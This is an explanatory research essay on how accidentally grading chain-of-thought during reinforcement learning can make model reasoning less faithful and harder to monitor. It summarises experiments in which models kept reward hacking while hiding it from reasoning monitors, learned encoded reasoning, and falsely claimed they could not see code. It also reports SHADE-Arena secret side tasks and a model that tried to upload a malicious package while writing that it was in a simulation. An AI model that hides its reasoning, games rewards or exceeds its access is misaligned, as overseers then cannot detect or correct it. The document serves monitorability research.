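The reinforcement learning update rule uses only the size of the reward, not the reason for it, so it can also reinforce reasoning that contributed nothing to the answer.

### Splitting the leaked reward

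Let R̄(*x*, *y*) be the average leaked reward over all the reasoning with which the model reaches output *y*. Any single reward is then

R(*x*, *c*, *y*) = R̄(*x*, *y*) + δ(*x*, *c*, *y*)

The output determines R̄, and δ is the amount this particular reasoning adds or subtracts. In the earlier chemistry example, if the model writes the two attempts equally often, δ is −0.15 for the admitted guess and +0.15 for the tidy derivation.

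The update splits in the same way:

∇J = E[(R̄ − b) ∇ log π(*y* | *x*)] + E[δ ∇ log π(*c* | *x*, *y*)]

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the model's chance of producing output *y* by any reasoning, and π(*c* | *x*, *y*) is the share of attempts producing *y* that use reasoning *c*. The remaining terms average to zero because δ averages to zero for each output and the shares always add up to one.

The R̄ term changes how often the model produces each output. It can also change the reasoning, but on average only to the extent that the reasoning affects the output. The δ term changes which reasoning accompanies a given output. With a clean reward, this term is zero. When the reasoning leaks and influences the reward, training favours higher-scoring reasoning even among attempts with identical outputs.

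*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the case where rewards are right-or-wrong and nothing leaks into them. All correct attempts in a group have the same advantage, so training doesn't favor any particular way of dividing the model's probability among them. A leak gives correct attempts different advantages, so training favors some of them over others.

Reasoning that helps the model find the answer is partly protected from being trained away. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and the grader adds 0.01 when the model leaves out a messy calculation. If leaving it out lowers the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 85%, the model loses 0.05 in expected reward and gains only 0.01, so the update favours keeping the calculation. If the chance falls only to 89.5%, the loss is 0.005 and the update favours dropping it. A weak leak should therefore remove mostly text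 the model doesn't need, which is consistent with Redwood's expectation that incidental remarks are the most vulnerable.

Some incriminating remarks do help the model earn its reward. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, give the example of a coding agent writing that it will try to skip some tests. The agent is more likely to skip them after writing this. Penalizing the remark could therefore reduce the cheating, or the model could learn to cheat without the remark.

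### Signs of good reasoning

A grader that reads a model's reasoning still cannot see the computation behind it. If one attempt solves a problem and another guesses the answer and then writes the same derivation, the grader receives identical text and has no basis for scoring them differently. It can reward only what appears in the text, such as confidence, tidy steps and a stated intention to follow the instructions. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that language-model graders marked more failed web tasks as successful when the agent's reasoning sounded confident or claimed progress, even though its actions were unchanged.

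These signs may be informative until training rewards them. Suppose a model made 100 correct attempts, working out the answer in 70 and guessing it in 30. It wrote a tidy derivation in 60 of the 70 worked attempts and 5 of the 30 guesses. A reader who saw a tidy derivation could be 92% confident that the model had done the work.

The leak rewards tidiness in both cases. If training continues until all 100 derivations are tidy, they will be easier to read, but only 70% of them will reflect real work, and a reader will no longer be able to use tidiness to tell which ones do.

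### Omission, justification and leftover text

The unfaithful reasoning that results can take different forms. Suppose the spreadsheet agent enters an invented figure of 4,200 for March.

The model could write only that it is filling in March and checking the total. Both statements are true, but they leave out the unflattering fact that it made up the March number. A leak can easily teach this kind of omission, because the model only has to stop writing something. Models also omit things without a leak. *TRACE* (2026) summarises earlier research in which reasoning models exploited hints but mentioned them only a minority of the time.

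The agent could instead settle on 4,200 and then write that the seasonal trend implies it. A grader may well score this after-the-fact justification above a bare omission because it looks like analysis. Finding such reasoning in a model does not prove there was a leak. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports that similar reasoning can emerge in ordinary reinforcement learning, with no direct pressure on the chain of thought, when instructions at test time conflict with what training rewarded.

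Other text persists because it was once correlated with reward. Early in training, writing out a list of the empty cells may help the agent fill them correctly, so training reinforces the list. Later the agent may not need the list, but it keeps writing it because a clean reward no longer creates pressure for or against doing so. Some researchers call this vestigial reasoning, after organs that have lost their function. Chance can also produce it. If a useless phrase happens to appear more often in the successful attempts within a small group, the update reinforces the phrase along with everything else in those attempts.

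Vestigial text misleads readers who think it produced the answer, even though it isn't deliberate concealment. A length penalty would tend to remove it. But if the chain of thought leaks into the reward and the grader scores this text higher because it looks careful, training can preserve it or spread it to other tasks.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether a model's answers depend on the reasoning before them. They cut the reasoning short at each token and measured how much the model's probability of giving its final answer changed. After they trained a small Qwen model on 40 tasks with rewards for the answer alone, this dependence fell on 19 tasks. On 18, it ended close to zero, so the model had in effect settled on its answer before it began to reason. The test cannot distinguish reasoning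 that justifies an answer already chosen from leftover text that no longer serves a purpose, and Yu and colleagues leave both explanations open.

The same theory suggests that repairing a leak may not undo its effects. If a leak taught the spreadsheet agent to leave out its guesses, and the omission doesn't change the spreadsheet, a clean reward won't, on average, push the agent to mention them again. Some other pressure might, such as a penalty for moving away from a version of the model from before the leak.

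### When grading could favour faithful reasoning

Mathematically, δ need not favour misleading text. Suppose the spreadsheet agent writes that it took the March figure from the sales ledger. A grader that also sees the agent's actions could check whether the agent opened the ledger and deduct marks if it had not. Training would then favour reasoning that matches what the agent did.

Such a check works for claims about actions, files and calculations, but it can't verify a claim about why the model preferred one answer, because the model's reason leaves no separate record. An agent that opened the ledger, ignored it and made up a number could still pass the check.

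A developer can also reward properties that a reader of the text cannot observe. Yu and colleagues added rewards for how much the answer depended on the reasoning and for whether another model could reach the same answer from the reasoning alone. Both properties improved, and accuracy was as high as under ordinary training. Both are only partial measures of faithfulness, because an answer can depend on the written steps even when the text omits a motive.

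But these rewards were deliberate. An accidental leak exposes the chain of thought to a grader designed to judge the output, so the resulting reward would favour faithful reasoning only by luck.

### A bonus of 0.01 after normalisation

Many versions of GRPO, including TRL's default, divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the effect of a small bonus depends on what else makes those rewards vary.

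Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task and all are correct, so each earns 1. The grader also receives the reasoning and adds 0.01 to the four attempts with tidier reasoning. The average reward is 1.005 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are +1 for the tidier attempts and −1 for the others. An even split between right and wrong answers would produce advantages of the same size.

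Now suppose four attempts are correct and four are wrong, and the grader adds 0.01 to the two tidier correct attempts and the two tidier wrong ones. The standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.5, because correctness accounts for nearly all the spread.

| Group of eight | Advantages of tidier attempts | Advantages of other attempts | Difference due to tidiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | +1 | −1 | 2 |
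| Four correct, four wrong | +1.01 if correct, −0.99 if wrong | +0.99 if correct, −1.01 if wrong | 0.02 |

The same bonus has a hundred times the effect in the group where every answer is correct.

The effect on one unusual attempt can be larger still. Suppose all eight attempts are correct, but one admits to a guess and loses 0.01 in reward for it. Its advantage is −2.65, and each of the others gets +0.38. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that no advantage in a group of G attempts can exceed √(G − 1) in size, which is 2.65 for a group of eight. The attempt that admits to a guess is therefore penalized as strongly as the method allows, and as strongly as a single wrong answer among seven correct ones.

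Without a leak, a model learns nothing from groups in which every attempt is right or every attempt is wrong. Bay and Yearick calculate that such groups would make up 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems with recorded success rates. A leak can cause the model to be trained on reasoning style alone in these groups. Some methods, such as DAPO, discard groups with no spread in reward. If the filter uses the total reward, a bonus of 0.01 is enough to keep the group in training. If it uses only correctness, the group is dropped and the leak has no effect.

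These groups are hypothetical, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's production algorithms are not public. The example is also extreme, because the correct attempts differ only in tidiness. If a language-model grader's scores already varied for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 0.1, tidiness would make a difference of about 0.1 instead of 2.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists Dr. GRPO and DeepSeek-V3.2 among the methods that leave out the division. Without it, a bonus of 0.01 changes the advantages by the same small amount in both groups.

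The division can determine whether a model learns a minor part of its reward at all. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to use tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The trained model followed the format 76% of the time with the division and 0% without it, though accuracy was similar. They attribute the failure to unstable training, so the format reward's smaller size may not fully explain it.

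GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them up. If tidiness were a separate reward with the same weight as correctness, GDPO would put the two on the same scale, even in the mixed group. Correctness and tidiness would each contribute +1 or −1, so a wrong answer with tidy reasoning would tie with a correct answer with less tidy reasoning.

### Redwood's linear estimate

In its review of OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood Research suggests a simpler way to judge the size of a leak, which is to divide the standard deviation of the reasoning's effect on the reward by the standard deviation of the whole reward. If the ratio is *s*, training on N episodes should change the reasoning about as much as training on *s* × N episodes in which the reasoning accounts for all the variation in reward. With a ratio of 0.0001, a million leaked episodes would have about the same effect as 100 such episodes.

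The share of variance is the square of this ratio. If the standard deviation of the reasoning's contribution is 1% of the whole reward's, the reasoning accounts for only 0.01% of the variance. Using that share in the estimate instead of the ratio would make the leak seem a hundred times weaker.

Redwood assumes plain policy gradients and small learning rates. Under a plain policy gradient, each part of the reward contributes to the update in proportion to its size, so halving δ halves the effect on the reasoning. Small learning rates mean each update barely changes the model, so the effects add up almost independently. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against linear scaling, but expects the teams running frontier training to know much more about it.

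Group normalisation breaks the first assumption because the divisor differs from group to group. For example, in 100 groups of eight attempts, 22 groups might be all correct, 22 all wrong, and 56 split evenly between right and wrong. In every group, the grader adds 0.01 for tidiness to half the attempts, spread evenly across right and wrong answers.

Over the whole set, the reward has a standard deviation of about 0.5 and the bonus contributes 0.005, so *s* is 0.01. By the linear estimate, training pushes towards tidiness 1% as hard as it would if the reward depended only on tidiness. After normalisation, tidiness changes the reward by 2 in the 44 unanimous groups and by 0.02 in the others, for an average of 0.89. That is 45% of the maximum of 2, or about 45 times the linear estimate of 1%. The factor would be smaller if other things also varied within the unanimous groups.

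Normalisation can change the direction of the average update as well as its size. *GradAlign* (2026) shows this with a model that chooses among three actions and trains on groups of two. In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference in reward, so a small difference counts as much as a large one.

The linear estimate also describes how strongly a reward pushes the model, but it doesn't predict where training ends up. When Liu and colleagues halved the weight of a length reward under GRPO, the share of overlong answers on a set of competition problems changed by only 0.2 percentage points. It rose clearly only when they cut the weight to a quarter. The length limit was easy to satisfy, so the model learned it almost fully even with the weaker reward. Tidy wording may be similarly easy to learn.

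### From a leakage rate to an effect

A leakage rate leaves out how strongly the grader responds to reasoning and how much training took place. Under Redwood's assumptions, the pressure on the reasoning is proportional to

N × *q* × *s*

where N is the number of episodes, *q* is the leakage rate and *s* is the ratio of standard deviations in the leaked episodes. Suppose one run has a million episodes, a leakage rate of 5% and a ratio of 0.001. Its leak is equivalent to 50 episodes that reward nothing but reasoning. Another run has 100 million episodes, a rate of 0.5% and a ratio of 0.01, which is equivalent to 5,000. The second run has a tenth of the leakage rate but a hundred times the pressure.

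With group normalisation, the effect also depends on when the leak occurs. A model that solves a task half the time gets all eight attempts right in 0.4% of groups. At a 90% success rate this rises to 43%, and at 99% to 92%. A leak late in training may therefore affect many more groups in which only the reasoning makes the rewards differ. *SAW* (2026) shows a related pattern in a model learning to use tools, whose correctness reward levelled off quickly while its format reward kept changing.

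An early leak, by contrast, acts while the model is still forming its reasoning habits, and later training can build on what the model learned from it. The theory does not establish whether early or late leaks do more damage, because that depends on the tasks and on which behaviors later rewards discourage.

Total volume matters most for rare statements, since training can penalise only what the model writes. If a model admits to a doubtful motive in 0.1% of leaked episodes, a run of a million episodes with 1% leakage contains about ten such admissions, while a run of 100 million contains about 1,000. Redwood Research expects different properties of reasoning to change at different speeds, so finding no change in how confident the reasoning sounds may be weak evidence that these admissions persist. It also thinks that even a tiny fraction of a frontier run could plausibly involve more reinforcement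 learning than almost any published experiment on how quickly training damages monitorability.

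## Controlled experiments on training with graded reasoning

Most controlled experiments on graded reasoning build on the March 2025 OpenAI study, in which Baker and colleagues made part of a model's reward depend on how a monitor judged its reasoning. Light training of this kind reduced cheating on programming tasks. With heavier training, the model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer revealed it.

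The experiment put deliberate pressure on one kind of thought, which is a much clearer signal than an accidental leak normally gives. Later experiments reproduced the result on small open models, but also showed that reasoning can become just as misleading when no grader reads it.

### A reasoning monitor in the reward

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Each of the three tasks had a known way to earn the reward without doing the work.

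- Python: the model saw two tests and earned the full reward for passing them. A third, hidden test showed whether its program worked in general.
- Hard maths: any negative number earned as much as the correct answer.
- Formalisation: the model translated theorems into Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs. The reward checked only that the translation compiled, so an empty statement would pass.

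In some runs, the reward also depended on a monitor, another copy of Qwen2.5-7B, which read the question and the reasoning but not the output. The model received a higher reward if the monitor judged that the model was not cheating. Training lasted between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, with three runs for each combination of task and reward.

On the Python task, the model cheated less for about the first 400 steps. It then went back to cheating, and the monitor no longer detected it. On the other two tasks, the monitor slowed the growth of cheating without stopping it. On all three tasks, the monitor became less accurate than it was for models trained on the task reward alone.

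Anwar and colleagues then had a stronger model rate the final reasoning from 0 to 4 on both legibility and coverage. Coverage is how completely the text sets out the steps needed to reach the answer.

| Task | Coverage, task reward only | Coverage, monitor added | Legibility, task reward only | Legibility, monitor added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.81 | 1.67 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Hard maths | 2.13 | 3.27 | 3.97 | 3.95 |
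| Formalisation | 0.98 | 0.97 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

On two tasks, grading the reasoning made it look considerably more complete and left it as readable as before, but made it less useful for detecting cheating. A developer who checked only coverage and legibility would have thought the training had improved the reasoning. This is the most direct experimental evidence that pressure on reasoning can make it look good without making it faithful.

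The experiment made cheating easy to learn, because Anwar and colleagues first fine-tuned the Python model on examples of cheating and gave the maths model hints about negative answers. A stronger monitor might also have kept detecting the cheating for longer. But they report similar results on the Python task for three other models, one of which had learned to reason from DeepSeek's outputs.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues measured how well one model hid its cheating after training against a monitor on the Python task. The model cheated in 86.3% of episodes. A monitor reading its reasoning flagged 1.4% of the episodes with cheating and 2.9% of the others, so a flag was, if anything, slight evidence that the model had not cheated. The researchers chose this model because it concealed its failures, so these rates show how bad the damage can get rather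 than how bad it usually is.

### Penalising particular words

A monitor makes a judgement, but some graders only search for words. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, trained the even smaller Qwen-2.5-3B on toy problems, such as multiplying two numbers, that it solved much better with written reasoning. The reward was

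*r* = *r*(task) − *p*(CoT)

where the first term was earned by a correct answer and the second was a penalty for using certain words in the reasoning. The forbidden words were ones that the model would normally need for the task.

When Skaf and colleagues penalized certain words in the reasoning, the model stopped using them and still solved the problems. In one task, they confirmed that the answers still depended on the written reasoning, so the model had not learned to solve the problems without it. In another, the model also stopped using words that the penalty did not cover.

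These experiments show that the effect can happen on tasks built to produce it. Skaf and colleagues report difficulty getting the result at all, and not every training run succeeded. Still, their grader is about the simplest that exists. A script meant to keep certain terms out of a model's answers would put this kind of pressure on the reasoning if a developer accidentally ran it on the whole response.

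### Penalising only the output

Some of the same effects appear when the grader never receives the reasoning. The clearest early evidence comes from *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on experiments with Qwen3-4B.

In the first experiment, the model read descriptions of objects, such as a shiny metal cube, and learned which of them set off a detector. It then had to predict whether a new object would set off the detector and give a short explanation. The reward fell each time the word "detector" appeared in the output. The penalty did not apply to the reasoning, but the word became rarer there too, and in some runs it disappeared.

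This might mean only that training made one word less likely everywhere. The second experiment was harder to explain that way. The model could run commands in a folder containing the program that checked its answers. The experimenters had altered the target answers, so the model could pass only by reading the stored answer or tampering with the program. Another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged whether the explanations accompanying the commands openly discussed reading the program, and the experimenters lowered the reward if they did. The judge did not see the reasoning or the commands.

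During training, the model became less open, in both its output and its reasoning, about reading the program. In most episodes, it claimed in its output that it couldn't see the code, even though it was reading the code in the same turn. The experimenters also applied the judge's test to the reasoning, purely as a measurement, and the score for open discussion fell from about 0.32 to about 0.13.

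That change reduced the pass rate from 93.8% without the judge's penalty to 82.6% with it. One commenter on the note took this as a sign that such penalties either make models less capable or do reduce some of the bad behaviour. But the first runs lasted only 10,000 episodes. In a single run of 40,000 episodes, the score for the reasoning fell to 0.05 and the pass rate was 87%, so more training made the reasoning less open and recovered part of the lost performance.

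Commenters also objected that the experiment used a single task with an easy cheat, that the honest route was blocked, and that the penalty came very close to targeting the reasoning itself. They expected a larger model to separate its reasoning from its output more clearly, which would weaken the spillover. The experimenters accepted these caveats but replied that they had not had to search for the result. Both forbidden phrases were the first they had tried, though the judge's instructions took a few attempts.

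One attempted remedy used separate models for the reasoning and the output, so that training one would not change the weights of the other. This sometimes preserved the word "detector" in the reasoning, but results varied widely between runs. It also made runs in the terminal task about 30% longer.

Separate models cannot remove all the spillover, because the output depends on the reasoning before it. Reasoning that avoids a word makes the output more likely to avoid it, so the reward still favours such reasoning. The experimenters therefore proposed a second remedy, which they had not yet tested. Let *g*(CoT) and *g*(out) be the directions in which the update changes the weights to make the reasoning and the output more likely. The ordinary update multiplies both by the full reward:

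(*r*(task) + *r*(penalty)) × (*g*(CoT) + *g*(out))

The proposed one applies the penalty to the output only:

*r*(task) × *g*(CoT) + (*r*(task) + *r*(penalty)) × *g*(out)

If separate models also wrote the reasoning and the final answer, the reasoning model would learn only from success at the task. However, a developer would need to know which part of the reward was likely to cause the problem, and a single preference score for a whole answer does not separate those parts.

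Spillover also complicates the study of leaks. If a model's reasoning becomes less candid after training with a grader that reads its whole response, some of the change might be spillover from grading the output. To isolate the effect of the leak, the experimenter needs to train a second model with the same grader reading only the output.

### Misleading reasoning that no grader caused

Even that second model would not start with perfectly faithful reasoning. Researchers usually measure this initial faithfulness by planting a hint in the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint when it changes the answer. In Anthropic's 2025 version of this test, reasoning models that used a hint usually didn't mention it.

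How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises another study, on 445 logic puzzles, in which the same model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. There is therefore no single baseline rate for judging a model affected by leakage, and a comparison needs to use the same hints on the same model with and without the leak.

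Chua and Evans also tested DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, which described the cue only 7% of the time. One explanation they offer is that training with reward models makes responses less faithful, and they report some supporting evidence from a separate experiment. If they are right, the gap between the two DeepSeek models is relevant to leakage, because a reward model scores a chat model's step-by-step reasoning as part of its answer. But the two models' training differs in many other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of grading.

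More recent experiments on newer models measure the effects that training can have without leakage. Yan and Hewitt's study of faulty output rewards paired each model, on all three tasks, with a control trained from the same starting point on the correct reward. The controls exploited the reward in 5% of episodes on average, compared with 87% for the models trained on the faulty reward. A monitor that read the reasoning of both scored only 0.13 on a scale where 1 means flagging all the exploitation caused by the faulty reward and nothing else.

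Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna as the monitor raised the average score by only 0.09, because a better monitor cannot find information that isn't in the reasoning. In some coding runs, the reasoning had shrunk to phrases such as "Output code". Yan and Hewitt also removed the stated word limit from the task where the reward favoured breaking it, so that the reward no longer contradicted the instructions. The average score for that task fell only slightly, from 0.21 to 0.19.

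The results varied widely when Yan and Hewitt repeated a run with a different random seed. For gpt-oss-20b on the coding task, the monitor's score averaged 0.27 over three runs, with a spread of the same size, because the reasoning stayed detailed in some runs and collapsed in others. If a developer retrained a model once without a leak and compared the two versions, the difference could easily come from chance.

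Anwar and colleagues found that even when models were trained on the task reward alone, their reasoning became misleading on the maths and formalisation tasks, and the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply. Grading the reasoning made this problem worse. They conclude that obfuscation, the loss of incriminating content from reasoning, is not purely a response to monitoring.

### How the damage grows with training

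Accidental leaks usually put much less pressure on the reasoning than these experiments do, so it matters how the effect changes with the amount of pressure. Several groups have measured reasoning at different points in training.

In their later paper, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model, to shorten its reasoning, using a length penalty tied to correct answers. They then combined the reasoning's legibility and coverage into one score out of 4.

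| Test questions | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| AIME (competition maths) | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 |

The second hundred steps lowered scores slightly less than the first hundred on all three sets. That roughly fits Redwood Research's assumption that small effects add up in proportion to training, at least over this short range. The loss on MMLU-Pro was only about 2%, so a developer who tested on those questions alone might have missed it. These scores measure whether a reader could follow the text to the answer, so they don't show whether the shorter reasoning was less honest.

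The effect can also change direction during training. *Taming CoT Obfuscation in VLMs* (2026) describes training Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepts images and text, on a safety dataset for 200 steps. The reward rose from 0.617 to 0.852. Monitorability, scored from 0 to 1, improved from 0.648 to 0.685 around step 80, then fell to 0.394 by the end. The measurements follow a single training run, so they show the effect of training longer but don't isolate what caused the fall.

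The Python experiment followed the same pattern. If Anwar and colleagues had stopped after 400 steps, they would have reported that grading the reasoning reduced cheating. So a reassuring result from a short experiment is weak evidence about a long training run, even if both apply the same pressure.

Training for longer differs from grading a larger share of episodes. In the Python and word-penalty experiments, the reward put pressure on the reasoning throughout training. When a leak affects only 2% of episodes, the model also trains on the other 98%, which might reinforce its old reasoning habits or leave the new ones unchanged. The theory discussed earlier suggests that a clean reward would not, on average, bring back omitted reasoning that makes no difference to the output, but these experiments did not test that.

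Yan and Hewitt also cite 2026 research in which reasoning became obfuscated when the reward for the reasoning conflicted with the reward for the output. Baker's experiment had such a conflict, because cheating earned reward and admitting it lost some. An accidental leak might create this conflict only in certain environments. If cheating earns no reward in an environment, a grader that penalizes thoughts about cheating puts less pressure on the model to obfuscate its reasoning.

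### Rewarding reasoning that reveals more

Grading can also push in the opposite direction. Anwar and colleagues added a reward for reasoning that makes the output easier to predict:

log π(*y* | *c*, *x*) − log (average of π(*y* | *c*′, *x*) over the group)

The first term uses the probability of the output *y* after the reasoning that preceded it. The second averages the probability of the same output over all the reasoning texts *c*′ in the group. For example, in a group of two attempts, an output might have a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the other attempt's reasoning. The average is 0.5, so the reward is log(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.59. If both attempts begin with the same stock phrase, the output is equally likely after either, and the reward is zero. Anwar and colleagues used groups of 16 attempts and divided the result by the length of the output.

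They added this to a reward that already included the monitor. The model unlearned its cheating on the Python task, never started cheating on the maths task, and cheated less on formalisation. Coverage rose to 2.60, 3.33 and 2.47 on the three tasks. On the first two, the monitor ended up nearly as accurate as when the reward was based directly on its accuracy, which requires knowing which outputs were cheats. The result is encouraging but not universal, since the later paper notes that earlier research on rewarding a monitor's accuracy found only small and inconsistent gains.

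A model rewarded for predictable outputs could exploit the reward by repeating its answer in its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues tested this by training GPT-OSS-120B for 500 steps on science questions. With an ordinary prompt, the answer appeared at least twice in 3.8% of the reasoning texts. With a prompt disclosing that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share rose to 55.1%. A judge found explicit attempts to exploit the grader in only about 1% of episodes, and the average reward changed little. The experiment still suggests that a model may reason quite differently when its prompt describes how its reasoning will be scored.

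The same kind of training can partly repair damaged reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues applied two versions of it to the model that had hidden nearly all its cheating. One version used only the new reward. The other also limited how far the model could change what it outputs after a given piece of reasoning, which discourages it from giving old phrases new private meanings.

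| Per 1,000 episodes (calculated from the published rates) | Cheats | Cheats the monitor missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 863 | about 851 | about 4 |
| New reward only | 107 | about 49 | about 179 |
| New reward and limit | 266 | about 167 | about 29 |

Most of the improvement came from the model cheating less, though it also became more candid. The repair did not restore full monitorability. Among the remaining cheats, the monitor caught 54.5% with the new reward alone and 37.4% with the limit added. The monitor also raised far more false alarms without the limit.

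On the model trained to reason briefly, the repair recovered 56.3% of the loss on science questions while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. On competition maths it recovered only 23.6%.

Yan and Hewitt instead told the model what its reward favours. They showed a language model sample outputs with their rewards and asked it to describe the pattern. Then they restarted training with the best description in the prompt for half the attempts, and trained the model to reason the same way when the description was absent. The share of exploiting episodes that the monitor caught rose from 18% to 85%. But on one task, which involved comparing answers written by two other models, the monitor also began to flag models trained on the correct reward as exploiting.

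*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) proposes rewarding a model when its reasoning discloses that it relied on a cue planted in the prompt. This also differs from the penalty in Baker's experiment, because the model gains from mentioning the cue's influence. Researchers designed all these methods to make reasoning more informative. A grader that receives reasoning by mistake was built to judge something else, so a developer should not expect a leak to make reasoning more informative.

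### From small experiments to long leaks

Most of the experiments in which reasoning was graded put strong, deliberate pressure on a small model for a short time. Accidental leakage in a large company's model is weak, affects a small part of training, and may continue through a very long run. The experiments show that graded reasoning can become misleading, but they cannot be used to estimate how much damage a 1.5% or 5.1% leakage rate would do.

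A rough calculation shows how uncertain the comparison is. Redwood guessed that the leaked episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking might contain 150 billion tokens, which would be 15 million episodes at an assumed 10,000 tokens each. If the spread in reward due to the reasoning were a thousandth of the total spread, the leak would be equivalent, under Redwood's linear rule, to 15,000 episodes in which only the reasoning affected the reward. That is similar to the 10,000 episodes that were enough to change Qwen3-4B's reasoning through its outputs alone. If the effect were ten times weaker, the leak would be equivalent to only 1,500 episodes.

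OpenAI knows how many episodes the leak actually affected. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI says that all but one of its follow-up experiments applied pressure to more samples than the leak did in any of its released models. Experiments on the scale of the leak are therefore possible, at least for a developer with OpenAI's resources.

A small model trained for the same number of episodes as a large one would still not be a good stand-in for it. OpenAI found that models' ability to control their own reasoning text increases with model size, though the gain tapers off, and decreases quickly with further training after the initial stage. A production model is larger and much more heavily trained than the models in most of these experiments. Its size might make it better at leaving things out of its reasoning, while the extra training might make it worse, and experiments on 3- to 8-billion-parameter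 models don't show which effect is stronger.

The models also cheated often in these experiments, so they were penalized constantly, whereas a leak in production training may lead to penalties for admissions that a model rarely makes.

An experiment that imitated a leak more closely would show the reasoning to an ordinary output grader in, say, 0%, 1%, 10% and 100% of episodes, with several runs at each level. The experimenter would continue training well after the reward levelled off, to catch late reversals, and would track a rare kind of admission as well as a common one. The runs at 0% would measure spillover, and the others would show whether a small leak has a proportionally small effect.

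OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear loss of monitorability from the company's own leaks, but OpenAI still expects that enough pressure on the reasoning would reduce it.

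## Whether the affected models reason less openly

Small experiments cannot establish how much the leaks harmed released models, so the developers have also tested those models directly. Anthropic suspects that Claude Mythos Preview became harder to monitor, while OpenAI found no measurable change in its GPT-5.4 models. Both companies struggle to separate the effect of a leak from the other changes between successive models.

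### Mythos Preview's ability to keep a secret

When Anthropic disclosed the leak in April 2026, it did not know whether the error had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. It thought the error might plausibly have affected opaque reasoning, which is the ability to complete a task without relying on legible reasoning about it, and secret-keeping, which is the ability to work without mentioning something. For example, a model that must never reveal a code word, even in its reasoning, needs to keep a secret but has nothing difficult to work out.

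Anthropic tested both abilities with SHADE-Arena, an evaluation that gives a model an ordinary task and a secret side task. It checks whether the model can complete the side task without a monitor noticing. Among transcripts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for previous models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic called this a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning.

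On Minimal-LinuxBench, a private evaluation that Anthropic considers closer to its own internal use, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus, depending on the setting. The increase therefore appeared clearly on only one of the two evaluations. Its size is also hard to judge without a count of transcripts. For example, five successes in 130 transcripts would give 3.8%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

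The low success rate might also understate the model's ability. In both evaluations, the prompt contains the secret, which may make the model more likely to mention it than if the secret were a goal it already had. Anthropic optimised the prompt for SHADE-Arena, but this had little effect on the results. A version of the model trained to comply with harmful requests did slightly worse, so reluctance to do the side task probably did not lower the score.

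Anthropic did not train the model specifically for these tasks because it thought that training directly against a monitor with access to the reasoning would make the model unrealistically good at them. A leak could also make the model better at them if the grader penalised reasoning about side tasks, although such reasoning would rarely appear in ordinary office tasks.

By August, Anthropic was less uncertain. According to Zvi's paraphrase of the Risk Report, the company believes the leakage substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, as reflected in SHADE-Arena, but sees no evidence that the model's reasoning became less faithful. Zvi gives no figures for either finding. If the August conclusion rests on the increase Anthropic reported in April, "substantially" is a strong word for a rise from about 0% to 3.8%.

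The result matters for Anthropic's wider argument about risk. One of the August report's main claims is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, partly because they are bad at keeping things out of their reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if that claim were wrong. A leak that taught a model to keep things out of its reasoning would therefore weaken the argument, even if the model never did so in ordinary work.

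### How monitorability can fall without a rise in unfaithfulness

Anthropic's two August findings are compatible because a model could get better at keeping secrets while mentioning hints as often as before. SHADE-Arena tests what a model can hide when it has instructions to do something secretly, whereas faithfulness tests that plant a hint include no instruction to hide anything.

The tests may also have been too insensitive to detect greater unfaithfulness. Suppose a leak reduced the share of hints that a model mentions from 40% to 37%. With 500 questions per model, chance alone would make the difference between the two rates vary by about three percentage points, so Anthropic could easily miss the drop.

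One test gives some evidence against a more extreme possibility, that the model hides information in the wording of its reasoning. When Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model solved the problems just as well, although paraphrasing should have destroyed any private code. The test does not detect omissions, because a paraphrase will also lack any motive that the original reasoning left out.

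Anthropic has also described a troubling case involving Claude Mythos 5, another model with leakage in its training. During a cybersecurity evaluation in which it had unintended access to the internet, the model made extensive efforts to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Anthropic reports that the model repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Its actions were consistent with knowing that it was on the real internet.

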